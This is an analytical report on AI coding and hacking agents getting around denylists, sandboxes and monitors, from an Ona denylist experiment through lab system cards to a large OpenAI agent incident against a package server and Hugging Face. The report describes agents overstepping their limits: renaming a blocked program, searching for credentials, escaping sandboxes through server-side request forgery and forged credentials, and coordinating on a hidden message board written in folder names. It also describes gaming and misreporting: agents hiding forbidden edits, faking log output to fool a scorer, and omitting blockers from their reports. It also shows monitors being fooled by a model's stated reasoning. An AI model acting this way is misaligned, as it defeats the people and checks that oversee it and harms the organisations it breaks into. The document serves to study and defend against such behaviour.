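The pilot used Claude Code with three models. With GLM-4.6, which isn't an Anthropic model, removing the block raised the number of overeager runs from none to 13 out of 76, or 17.1%. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8%.

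Chance is an unlikely explanation for the GLM result. If the block made no difference, each of the 13 scenarios whose outcome changed would have been equally likely to change in either direction. The probability that all 13 would change the same way is

2 × (½)¹³ ≈ 0.00024.

The size of the effect is much less certain. Qu and colleagues picked the 76 scenarios by hand and treat the increase as an upper bound. In the main set, where they varied several other features at once, GLM's rate was 14.4% when nothing mentioned the scope and 11.8% when the prompt stated what was out of scope. That gap of 2.6 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The pilot's results were also unstable, since a third model with no consent block had a rate of 21.1% in one version and 6.6% in another.

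The harness seems to matter more. In the main set, Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and 1.1% inside OpenHands. Confirmation prompts were off in both, so the rate was presumably lower in OpenHands because its agent stopped to ask more often, not because a permission layer intervened. The tendency to overreach therefore depends partly on the harness, and results from one harness may be a poor guide to the same model's behavior in another.

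Despite their name, the study's "toctou-race" scenarios do not measure whether agents exploit race conditions to get past checks. They produced the highest rate of any category in Claude Code, 73%, partly because the automatic scorer could flag a run when there was nothing to find. If every hit in those 15 scenarios were false, Claude Code's overall rate in that repeat of the experiment would fall only from 12.4% to about 10.2%.

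### Cheating on hacking tests

AISI has come closer to measuring a tendency to bypass controls. All the frontier models it tested tried to cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. OpenAI's GPT-5 models mostly attacked systems outside the test or searched the internet for answers, while Claude models tended to bypass sandbox restrictions. AISI attributes much of this behavior to how developers train a model, not to ability alone, which is a good reason to estimate *t* and *s* separately.

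However, these models were already hacking on request. A model with permission to break into one system may treat that permission as covering the next, whereas a model asked to build a recipe website has no permission to hack that it could extend.

An incident in July 2026 shows how unclear the limits of a hacking task can be. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine evaluation and found that agents had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, such tests give agents open internet access and disable some safety filters. OpenAI attributes two of the actions to GPT-5.6 Sol, including the use of an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public view. AISI regards the lack of explicit instructions on how the agents could use the internet as a possible contributing cause.

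### The missing measurement

None of these evaluations measures how often a model exploits a planted naming, timing or deputy flaw when its instructions don't mention escaping. SandboxEscapeBench has planted flaws, but the model is told to exploit them. Qu and colleagues use ordinary requests but leave almost no controls in place. Rashidi's survey shows the same imbalance, with six papers on escape and adversarial benchmarks and only one on actions beyond a task's scope.

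A suitable test would give a model an ordinary task, a control that blocks part of it, and a known hole in that control. It would have to record failed attempts too, because they count toward *t*. It would also need many runs. If the true rate of bypasses is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives, for small *p*,

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Even 500 runs without a bypass would still be compatible with a bypass rate of about 0.6%. At that rate, a product that handles millions of tasks would have about 6,000 bypasses per million.

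Realistic tests are also hard to build. Anthropic found that its automated tests struggled to reproduce the long sessions on networked computers in which early versions of Mythos Preview took their most reckless actions, including bypasses during ordinary work. The tests gave no clear warning of how serious the problem was, so Anthropic learned this from its own staff's use of the model.

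## Bypasses nobody asked for: a Claude Code experiment and the laboratories' own reports

In March 2026, Ona, which sells a platform for running coding agents, published a small experiment close to the missing test, in which a flawed control blocked part of an ordinary task (Ona, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have since described similar behavior in their own models, much of it during real work.

### A forbidden program under another name

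Ona used Claude Code's denylist to forbid a program that JavaScript developers commonly use. While working on a task, the agent referred to the program's file by a different name, which led to the same file but didn't match the rule, so the permission layer let the command through. Claude Code's sandbox then blocked the program, and the agent ran it without the sandbox.

The first step exploited a canonicalization bug, because nothing converted the two names to one form before comparing them with the rule. Chen and Lin showed that most denylists have gaps, but they did not show that an agent would look for one. The Cursor agent that got past its user's denylist may have done so by accident. Claude Code changed the name after a refusal, which is much harder to explain as habit. It also openly explained how it did this.

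Ona writes that in the second step the agent "disabled the sandbox" and doesn't mention an approval. Claude Code can ask to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox, and some settings don't require a person's approval. If a person approved the request, the agent used a route that Anthropic provides, and the person shares the responsibility. If the settings required no approval, the sandbox was optional for the agent and hardly a second layer of security. Either way, this step didn't depend on a misread name, and nothing in Ona's account suggests that the agent found a flaw in the sandbox itself.

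Ona stresses that there was "no jailbreak, no adversarial prompting". That seems fair for the first bypass, when the agent was trying to finish its task. But a later run was a directed test, because the experiment's author, Leonardo Di Donato, asked the agent to find a way to run the program. Ona's announcement doesn't mention this request, so readers could easily credit the agent with more initiative than it showed.

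The announcement also doesn't report the number of runs. It describes one sequence of events with the denylist and the sandbox, and another with Ona's own product. This is enough to show that an agent can bypass a rule without being asked to, but an episode chosen for a product launch can't show how often that happens.

### The remedy Ona sells

The product is Veto, which works in the kernel and identifies a program by a cryptographic hash of its contents. Renaming or copying a file doesn't change its hash. In the path notation, Veto checks the file *u(n)* that is about to run, rather than the name *n* that a text rule checks. Ona argues that established Linux security tools mostly identify programs by path and so share the denylist's weakness.

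With Veto on, the agent tried other names and a renamed copy, and every attempt failed. After nearly two minutes it reported that it had "hit a wall". It then bypassed Veto in a way Ona had not anticipated. Veto was checking the usual operation for starting a program, and the agent used a different operation to load the program's code. Ona calls this "a bounded problem", because the kernel can detect every operation that loads code, and network controls can limit what the program does afterwards. Ona plans to extend Veto to network access, files and memory. It deserves some credit for publishing the gap, though the announcement's heading "Veto held" applies only to the attempts before the bypass.

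Blocking by hash also misses new versions of a program, because their hashes differ, and other programs with the same effect, because they were never on the list. Veto would therefore fix the fault in Ona's denylist but not the larger one that Chen and Lin measured.

### What earlier versions of Mythos Preview did at work

Anthropic had far more sessions to draw on, because its staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026. In the model's system card, Anthropic reports that earlier versions searched the computer's running programs for credentials and tried to get around sandboxing and raise their own permissions. In several cases the model obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, including some for messaging services and source code. It also edited files it had no permission to edit, and ran code through a tool meant only for editing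 files. Once it altered a running MCP server to try to change where the server sent its data.

Occasionally this happened after an explicit warning from the harness not to work around the obstacle, so an unnoticed limit can't explain those cases. These bypasses were unprompted, unlike the same model's escape, which a simulated user had requested.

The system card gives too little technical detail to classify most of them. The misused editing tool and the altered MCP server look like confused deputy problems, because in each case a program had more authority than the model was supposed to have. The searches for credentials seem to have relied mainly on overly broad permissions.

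Anthropic counted "a few dozen significant incidents" during internal use. That total includes other reckless acts, such as publishing internal material by mistake, so the number of bypasses was smaller. The attempt rate can't be calculated without the number of tasks.

The two rates in the system card are for concealment. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, an earlier version took an action it appeared to recognize as forbidden and then tried to hide it. Automated monitoring found clear cases in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. After one unauthorized edit, for example, the model made sure the change wouldn't appear in the project's history. In another case, Claude Code's automatic mode blocked a request to start a process with raised permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then disguised the request and tried again. Automatic mode blocked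 the second attempt too.

Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its assigned tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goal. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) adds that similar behavior appeared during training, when the model sometimes expanded its access after being blocked.

Nearly all the incidents, and all the most severe ones, involved earlier versions. Anthropic changed the training several times in response and saw no clear cover-ups by the final version. The final version still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake, and Anthropic writes that the tendencies "do not appear to be completely absent". The system card came out only six weeks after the first internal release, and the final version was in use for only part of that time, so its cleaner record is weaker evidence than it may seem. Anthropic also advised outside users not to deploy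 the model where a reckless action could do lasting harm.

### An hour spent looking for a way out

An internal OpenAI model trained to work for very long periods showed the same behavior. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test in which the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions ask participants to submit results on GitHub.

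The model followed the contest's instructions. The sandbox blocked outside access, so the model spent about an hour looking for a vulnerability, found one and published its result. Earlier models had also tried to submit, but found no vulnerability and gave up.

OpenAI doesn't describe the flaw. It may have been a misread name, a race condition, a confused deputy or something else, so the case is evidence about the model's behavior but not about any class of bug.

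Nobody asked the model to escape, but the idea of publishing came from the contest's organizers, who had written an ordinary instruction for human participants. The model read that instruction and followed it over what OpenAI had said. A prompt injection reaches a model in the same way, but a filter for hostile instructions would not have flagged this one.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Several later records cite the OpenAI model's work, including an entry by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The consequences were mild, even useful, but if the submission had contained a password or a customer's data, OpenAI could not have taken that back either.

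The case also shows how persistence affects both quantities in the earlier formula. A model that returns to the user at the first obstacle has an attempt rate, *t*, near zero. One that searches for an hour attempts a bypass more often, and each attempt is more likely to succeed, even if the model knows no more about security.

In another case, the model disguised a credential and stated that it was doing so to get past a scanner. OpenAI's explanation is that each step of a long task can look acceptable even when the outcome is not. A permission layer that judges one tool call at a time is inherently prone to missing such outcomes.

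OpenAI paused internal use of the model, built tests from the incidents, trained the model to retain instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it. In replays of a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity.

One of the missed cases fits that label poorly. To use a command-line tool, the model started a second Codex session in "YOLO mode". The session did no reported harm, but the model had removed a control when it didn't need to. In another missed case, the model logged in to other machines belonging to its user and tried and failed to reach some belonging to other employees.

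OpenAI restored limited access and reported on July 20 that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. The report gives no circumvention rates for the model before or after the changes.

### When the sandbox was already open

Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed incidents that caused more harm than any of these but involved no bypass. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers tests in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve secret information. The prompt said the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

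Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six, in three separate incidents, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organizations. A later review found a seventh run that the first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers all four incidents:

| Model | What it broke into | How it interpreted the target |
|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | An unrelated organization's machine | As part of the exercise |
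| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | As a real company that was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A security company that had installed its malicious software package | As part of a simulated internet |
| Internal research model | A company near its target on the network | As part of a simulation, until it recognized the company and stopped |

The connection was open, so these models did not have to find a hole in a sandbox. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction noting that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape". The models had also been told to attack something, and nobody had told them which systems were off limits. The incidents are therefore poor evidence about bypasses, but they help show what a model does when it discovers that a limit described in its prompt doesn't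 exist.

### The model that stopped

In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three models then under review, had stopped its attack unprompted once it identified the target as real. Anthropic concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure in the model's own conduct.

By September, Anthropic had largely withdrawn that reading. Its researchers replayed the session many times from the point where the model had stopped. Within the next ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of the replays. If every stretch of ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance of stopping within 100 actions would be

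1 − (1 − 0.055)¹⁰ ≈ 43%.

Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent. If they aren't, a model that carries on once may carry on indefinitely.

The replays also showed that a working way to quit would have helped. When the instructions gave the research model a command for ending a broken task, and promised no penalty for using it, the model quit every time within four turns of losing its original target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to quit when its task became impossible, but another misconfiguration had broken the command. It kept working, eventually against other targets, and tried to quit seven more times along the way. A working quit command is easy to add to a harness, and it might prevent some bypasses too.

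Reminders in the prompt helped less. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. Instructions seem to have less effect as a model continues with its own plan, which is another reason to have the operating system enforce a limit.

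Anthropic also tested whether its safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Claude Code's automatic mode would have denied 66% of the actions by Mythos 5 and 55% of those by Opus 4.7, but only 7% of those by the research model. In a limited number of replays, Mythos 5 often responded to a refusal by trying a slight variation of the same action, which automatic mode usually refused as well.

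A separate monitor, which reviews sessions afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning, which described everything as a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. It had failed for much the same reason that a denylist fails when it relies on the text of a command.

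### How often models try to leave a simulated sandbox

The September assessment also includes a measurement close to the one missing from the escape benchmarks. Anthropic gave its models tasks in software engineering, data engineering and running online services that they could not complete without probing or breaking the boundary of a simulated sandbox. The table shows how often each model made a concrete, unsanctioned attempt to cross that boundary.

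| Model | Runs with an attempted escape |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0% |

(Anthropic's text singles out Mythos 5 as the most likely to try, but its own figure for Sonnet 4.6 is higher.)

These numbers are far higher than the attempt rate in ordinary work, because every task had an obstacle. Suppose a control blocks something essential in a share *b* of ordinary tasks, and the model tries to get past it in a share *a* of those. The attempt rate is then

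*t* = *b* × *a*.

The table estimates *a*. If a sandbox blocked one task in 100, Opus 5's rate of 15% would mean about one attempt per 670 tasks. Nobody has published a good estimate of *b*, which must vary widely between projects. The table also doesn't show how many attempts would have succeeded against a real sandbox.

Even *a* may be too high, because the program that ran the tests tried to provoke misbehavior. Mythos 5.1 made no attempts, but if this set of tests used 150 runs, as a related set did, its true rate could still be about 2%. Anthropic says the model "almost never" tried.

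Still, the fall from Mythos 5 to its successors is too large to dismiss. Anthropic suspects that the bypasses come mainly from reward hacking, in which a model learns during training to get credit for a task by exploiting a flaw in it. It has removed many of these flaws, and it also trains newer models on tasks with a legitimate block, where they are rewarded only for accepting failure and leaving the block alone.

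Anthropic had early versions of those tasks when it developed Mythos 5, and trained one version of the model with them and one without. It released the version without them, which staff found more usable. It also had weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake. The decision was understandable at the time, but it shows that a developer can partly choose how readily a model works around a block, and that users may prefer a model that does so more readily.

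### The system cards of late 2026

The incidents led Anthropic to raise its formal assessment of risk. In April, it had judged the overall risk from Mythos Preview's alignment to be very low. In the September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it put the risk of catastrophic harm at "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosures. Catastrophic harm is a much larger danger than a bypassed sandbox, but bypasses were part of the evidence.

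Mythos 5 was also involved in the incident that AISI reported. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) of a hacking test. Internet access was on by design, so this isn't a bypass rate either.

OpenAI now tests for this behavior more directly. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations of whether the model respects Codex's automatic reviewer, heeds warnings, and declines to exploit a honeypot, a deliberately planted temptation, while working on difficult hacking problems. Unlike most studies of overreach, the honeypot test includes a planted hole, but its setting is still a hacking exercise.

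GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, according to OpenAI's announcement. But in two tests it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this under "Blocker Deception". Such an omission leaves the user unable to tell whether the model solved the problem, skipped it or found a way around it, though the omission is not itself a bypass. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions.

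Better scores are also becoming harder to interpret, because models increasingly recognize tests. The GPT-6.2 card, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports more signs of this in Astra than before. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model, show a similar trend. Anthropic's tools linked the model's internal awareness of being tested to a choice it made in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, the model with no escape attempts. As cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes what the model does.

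A model's recognition that it is being tested could push the rates either way. It may behave better than it would at work, so a low score may understate the problem. But in Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only in runs where they had stated that the environment was fake. If the same is true of sandboxes, some of the recorded escape attempts came from models that did not think the boundary was real, and the rates in ordinary work could be lower than the tests suggest.

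## OpenAI's agents and the package server, May to July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were taking a hacking test escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No published case of agents getting around their limits is more serious. The models escaped through an ordinary internal server, which had several flaws of the kinds described in earlier sections. Unlike the Claude models that mistook real companies for part of an exercise, many of these agents wrote in their reasoning that they did not have permission for what they were doing.

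### One permitted connection

OpenAI gave each training or test run its own container. Many containers had no internet access, but agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch packages from an internal server. The server ran Artifactory, a product of the company JFrog. When an agent asked for a package, the server downloaded it from a public registry, kept a copy and passed it on. In the hacking test, the containers were supposed to have no other network access, according to OpenAI (2026). (In some other runs, agents could also read web pages through a separate cache with its own controls.)

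This arrangement had two weaknesses even before anyone found a flaw in the software. The agents had no direct internet access but the server did, so an agent that controlled the server's requests would in effect be online. Many containers also shared one login that let them store files on the server as well as fetch them, so they could leave messages for each other even though OpenAI meant to isolate them.

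The test was *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 898 real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, a browser's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. The agent gets the vulnerable program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and must turn these into a working attack on a target set up for the purpose. It proves success by retrieving a secret string, called the flag, which it can reach only by running unauthorized code. In the benchmark's published design, a second model then reads the agent's log to check that it used the intended flaw and not an easier one. When the benchmark came out in May, the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, solved 157 tasks with a two-hour limit on each.

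### From a spreadsheet to Hugging Face

The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 8 | A spreadsheet task in a training run depends on files that the agent can't reach. The agent tries to make the package server fetch them and fails, but leaves a file on the server |
| May 12–13 | Another agent leaves a note on the server asking for a missing file. Other agents find such notes and begin to use the server as a message board |
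| May 26 | Agents succeed in reaching the internet through the server |
| June 26 | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator rights on the server |
| July 4–7 | The agents' traffic brings the server down. OpenAI discovers the compromise, rebuilds the server and resumes the tests |
| July 8–9 | Agents reach the internet again through a different flaw and start a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
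| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing which model was behind it |
| July 19–21 | OpenAI investigates an alert, connects it to the break-in and discloses its models' part |

The agents got into Hugging Face with login tokens that users had exposed publicly, and through flaws in how the company's servers processed uploaded datasets. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that handle datasets, gained administrator access to one cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

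OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents' activity earlier. On May 26, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, a security alert led staff to the agents' activity on the package server, and the staff advised that the test could continue. After the outage in July, OpenAI wiped the server and blocked the flaws it had found, but the leaders of the response did not realize how much the agents were communicating. About 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents were on the internet again.

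An internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents carried out most of the attack. The model had been in training while the first message board and the first route to the internet were open, so it may have learned in May and June some of what it did in July.

### Where the server's checks failed

The agents reached the internet mainly by using the package server as a confused deputy. They could not connect to outside addresses themselves, but they found ways to make the server fetch from addresses of their choice and return the result, a technique called server-side request forgery. Like the compiler in Hardy's story, the server used its own authority for a requester that had none. Between July 27 and August 25, JFrog published at least six advisories about flaws of this kind in Artifactory, most of them in the code for one type of repository.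 OpenClaw's repeated flaws followed a similar pattern.

The rule suggested earlier for helpers such as Ana's code editor, that a helper should do only what everyone who supplied its input may do, would make a package server useless. Its whole purpose is to do something the agents may not. The server's owner therefore has to delegate a set of actions, *D*, such as downloading packages from certain registries. For a request from *w*, the server *h* should then do only

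*A(h)* ∩ (*A(w)* ∪ *D*).

OpenAI intended *D* to be small but relied on the server's own code to keep it that way. A separate firewall that let the server connect only to approved registries would have kept most of the limit in place when that code failed. It might not have kept all of it, because an approved registry can also become a relay, as the approved server did in the Vercel case.

CVE-2026-66384 is a canonicalization bug in Artifactory, which used the same request to decide where in its cache to keep a container image and which image to download. The agents found a request that the two parts of the program read differently, so the server downloaded the agents' image and stored it under the name of a trusted one. In the earlier notation, *c(n)* was the trusted image and *u(n)* was the agents' own. The agents were trying to get a target they had to attack to restart from the substituted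 image and so run their code. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did so, and the break-in at Hugging Face did not involve this flaw.

JFrog classifies the bug as path traversal because it let a user write outside the intended cache folder, and fixed it in versions 7.146.35 and 7.161.16. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-66384* (2026) lists a severity of only 5.3 and credits an OpenAI employee with the discovery, although OpenAI says an agent had already found and used the flaw. CISA lists it as a known exploited vulnerability, according to stack.watch's *Auth Write Outside Docker Cache Path in JFrog Artifactory* (2026). As with host names, the general fix is to interpret the request once and use that result to decide both what to download and what to name the stored copy.

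On July 13, the agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory, which unpacked data from a software package, in a way that could run code, before checking that this was safe. This was not a race, because the use (*t₂*) came before the check (*t₁*), as with Claude Code's trust dialog. The agents' code took the key the server uses to sign administrator credentials. Six days later, agents running a different model found that key in a part of the server's storage that anyone could read, and made themselves administrators again.

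The compromise in June involved the service that renews credentials. A credential carries a signature to show that the server issued it. An agent presented a forged administrator credential with an invalid signature, and the service returned a valid one with the same rights. This too resembles a confused deputy, because the service signed a claim the agent had made up. JFrog fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-65616, in version 7.146.27. On the same day, it published an advisory for almost the reverse mistake in older versions, which checked a credential's signature and issuer but not what the credential permitted.

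The agents did not exploit any flaw to create the message board. In May, they used the shared login as OpenAI had set it up. After OpenAI removed that login in July, they found they could still create folders, and wrote their messages in the folder names. Permission to create something and choose its name is also permission to publish text, which is easy to overlook when deciding what an isolated program may do.

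### What the agents had been asked to do

OpenAI told the ExploitGym agents to hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous cyber work, and had not turned on the safeguards it had built for its long-running model. But the instructions limited each agent to one target and one flaw. Nobody asked the agents to attack the package server, the virtual machine around their container or another company.

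These bypasses were therefore unprompted, but as in AISI's hacking tests, permission to attack one system probably made them more likely. The incident is poor evidence of how often agents would make such bypasses in ordinary work.

The spreadsheet task of May 8 is better evidence on that point. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet, but the sandbox blocked access to Google Drive files that the task referred to. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried to turn the package server into a relay. It failed, so the episode bears on the attempt rate used in escape tests, *t*, and not on the success rate, *s*. The note of May 12 came from a similar situation, in which an agent lacked a protein database file. OpenAI does not say what task the first agents to succeed, on May 26, were working on.

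OpenAI's accounts of that first attempt differ. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), which reports on a talk by OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference on August 5, describes the task as a cybersecurity evaluation. The technical report's version is probably right because it is later, more detailed and first-hand. The difference matters because a hacking test encourages an agent to look for vulnerabilities and a spreadsheet task does not.

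In another training task, an agent's bypass succeeded. The agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a mock social media site, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser ran with administrator rights, used them to gain the same rights for itself, and changed the time directly. This was a confused deputy problem in an ordinary office task, because the browser had more authority than OpenAI meant the agent to have. The agent received a reward for the bypass.

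### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the attack in July. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the July message board, which sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public.

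OpenAI had started at least tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 that found the board were at most about 6% of the total. But of the 533 agents that were active on the board as the attack took off, over 90% quickly joined in. Most of these agents might never have attacked Hugging Face if others had not already shown them how, so a test that runs each agent alone would miss this effect.

Wijk and colleagues checked transcripts for signs that the agents knew they were exceeding their task. In those transcripts, agents often wrote that what they or others were doing was not intended, and none concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the test. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

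A few agents acted on such doubts. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, calling it social engineering, and the agent that had proposed it dropped the idea. No agent alerted a human. An automated search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered doing so, and one reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task.

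OpenAI first explained, in July, that the models were looking for test solutions in Hugging Face's database. Some were, but Wijk and colleagues found that most were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed that a second model would read their logs and disqualify them for getting the flag the wrong way.

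OpenAI had not used that check, so an agent could have scored full marks by submitting the flag. Much of the effort against Hugging Face went into learning how to fool a check that was not in use.

The same belief led agents to tamper with their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent made the log show a false result for a command. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents said they aimed to deceive the scorer, not people. But people also rely on these logs to find out what an agent did, and the investigators can't rule out that they missed subtler cases.

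They also had only six days at OpenAI's offices and were limited to seven agreed questions and a range of dates that OpenAI set. OpenAI selected about 1,300 transcripts for them by searching its records, and it could redact non-public information from their report. They could not run the research model. They had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it, even though agents running that model had taken part in the attack. They write that they cannot rule out that it misled them.

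Wijk and colleagues tested whether the transcripts were complete by trying to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, so the count of agents is fairly reliable. But most of the transcripts had small gaps, and together they contained only a little over 90% of that activity. The finding about awareness rests on between 10 and 30 transcripts, which is enough to show that such reasoning was common but too few to give a precise share. The investigation did not cover the events of May, so the account of the spreadsheet task, which is the best evidence of a bypass attempt without any encouragement to hack, comes from OpenAI alone.

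### Impossible tasks and rewarded shortcuts

Across many attempts, no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, according to OpenAI. These are 22% of the benchmark, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

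Some of the 198 tasks that no model had solved may be very hard rather than impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate from the benchmark's creators that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. Even 30% would be about 270 tasks, more than the 198. Either the estimate is too high, or some of the recorded solutions used a different route, which OpenAI's scorer would not have detected.

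OpenAI gave agents different amounts of reasoning, in some cases far more than its products offer, and those given more were also more likely to join the message board. Because OpenAI set the amounts, this is stronger evidence of causation than the link with unsolved tasks, where difficulty and time spent are hard to separate. The pattern also fits the earlier case of OpenAI's long-running model. If an agent has a small chance of trying something forbidden at each step, a longer run gives it more chances to do so.

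The whole chain of events took 3 million GPU hours, according to JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026). That is about 340 years on one GPU. The incident is therefore much better evidence of what many persistent agents can do together than of what one coding agent might do in an afternoon.

Training seems to have made the behavior more common. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning its models wrote during training and found that out-of-bounds probing of their environment increased over part of one run that contributed to the research model. The probing was especially common when an expected tool or connection didn't work. In another task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw that let it reach the original, copied it and received a reward.

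The overall rate of improvised messages between agents stayed roughly level during training, but more serious cases, such as sharing data without permission, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the habit came from training with an official collaboration tool, where contacting other agents is useful and permitted.

This explanation is close to Anthropic's suspicion that bypasses come mainly from reward hacking. It also means that a hole in a training sandbox can do more damage than one in a finished product. An agent that gets through a hole in a product causes one incident, but rewarding an agent for doing so in training makes the next version of the model more likely to look for holes elsewhere. Fixing the hole later doesn't undo what the model has already learned.

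OpenAI's evidence for the trend is retrospective and covers selected training runs. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behavior arose, so nobody outside the company has confirmed the trend. But OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate a finding that reflects badly on its training.

### Under 1% of the baseline

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its assigned target during ExploitGym. The baseline runs used the lighter, more generic prompts that OpenAI uses to test its research models. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the baseline when the model ran with the harness and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) of OpenAI's products. Codex's system prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds.

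The effect is large for a change that involves no retraining. It agrees with Qu and colleagues' finding that a model's tendency to overreach depends heavily on the harness. It also suggests that users of OpenAI's products face a much smaller risk than the incident alone implies.

But the figure is a ratio, so it doesn't give the remaining rate. If 1,200 agents in a large test would misbehave without the production prompt, reducing that to 1% would leave 12. One agent started the July message board, and one found the logins for Hugging Face, so 12 could be enough to begin something similar, though they would have fewer others to recruit. OpenAI reports that the rate "can" drop this far, which may describe the best result rather than the average.

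It is also unclear how well the effect lasts in long sessions. In Anthropic's replays, reminders about scope quickly lost much of their effect. Some of the agents on the message board ran for days. An attacker who takes over an agent through prompt injection may also get it to disregard its system prompt. A good prompt makes attempts rarer but doesn't fix the flaws in the server.

OpenAI also tested Codex's automatic reviewer, a second safeguard from its products. In preliminary experiments on sessions from the incident, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session. Unlike a system prompt, a reviewer can block an action after the model has decided to take it. It might still have had trouble detecting messages hidden in folder names, because each name looks harmless on its own.

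### OpenAI's repairs

On July 5 and 6, OpenAI removed the shared login, blocked the vulnerable parts of Artifactory and restricted the requests that agents could send to it. These repairs dealt with particular flaws, and the agents then found others in the same server. OpenAI had patched the flaws it knew about within two days of the outage, but it still lost control of the agents that week. JFrog argues that the speed of repair is now the leading factor in security, but fast repair was not enough here. Detection took longer than repair, since the agents had held administrator rights for nine days before anyone noticed.

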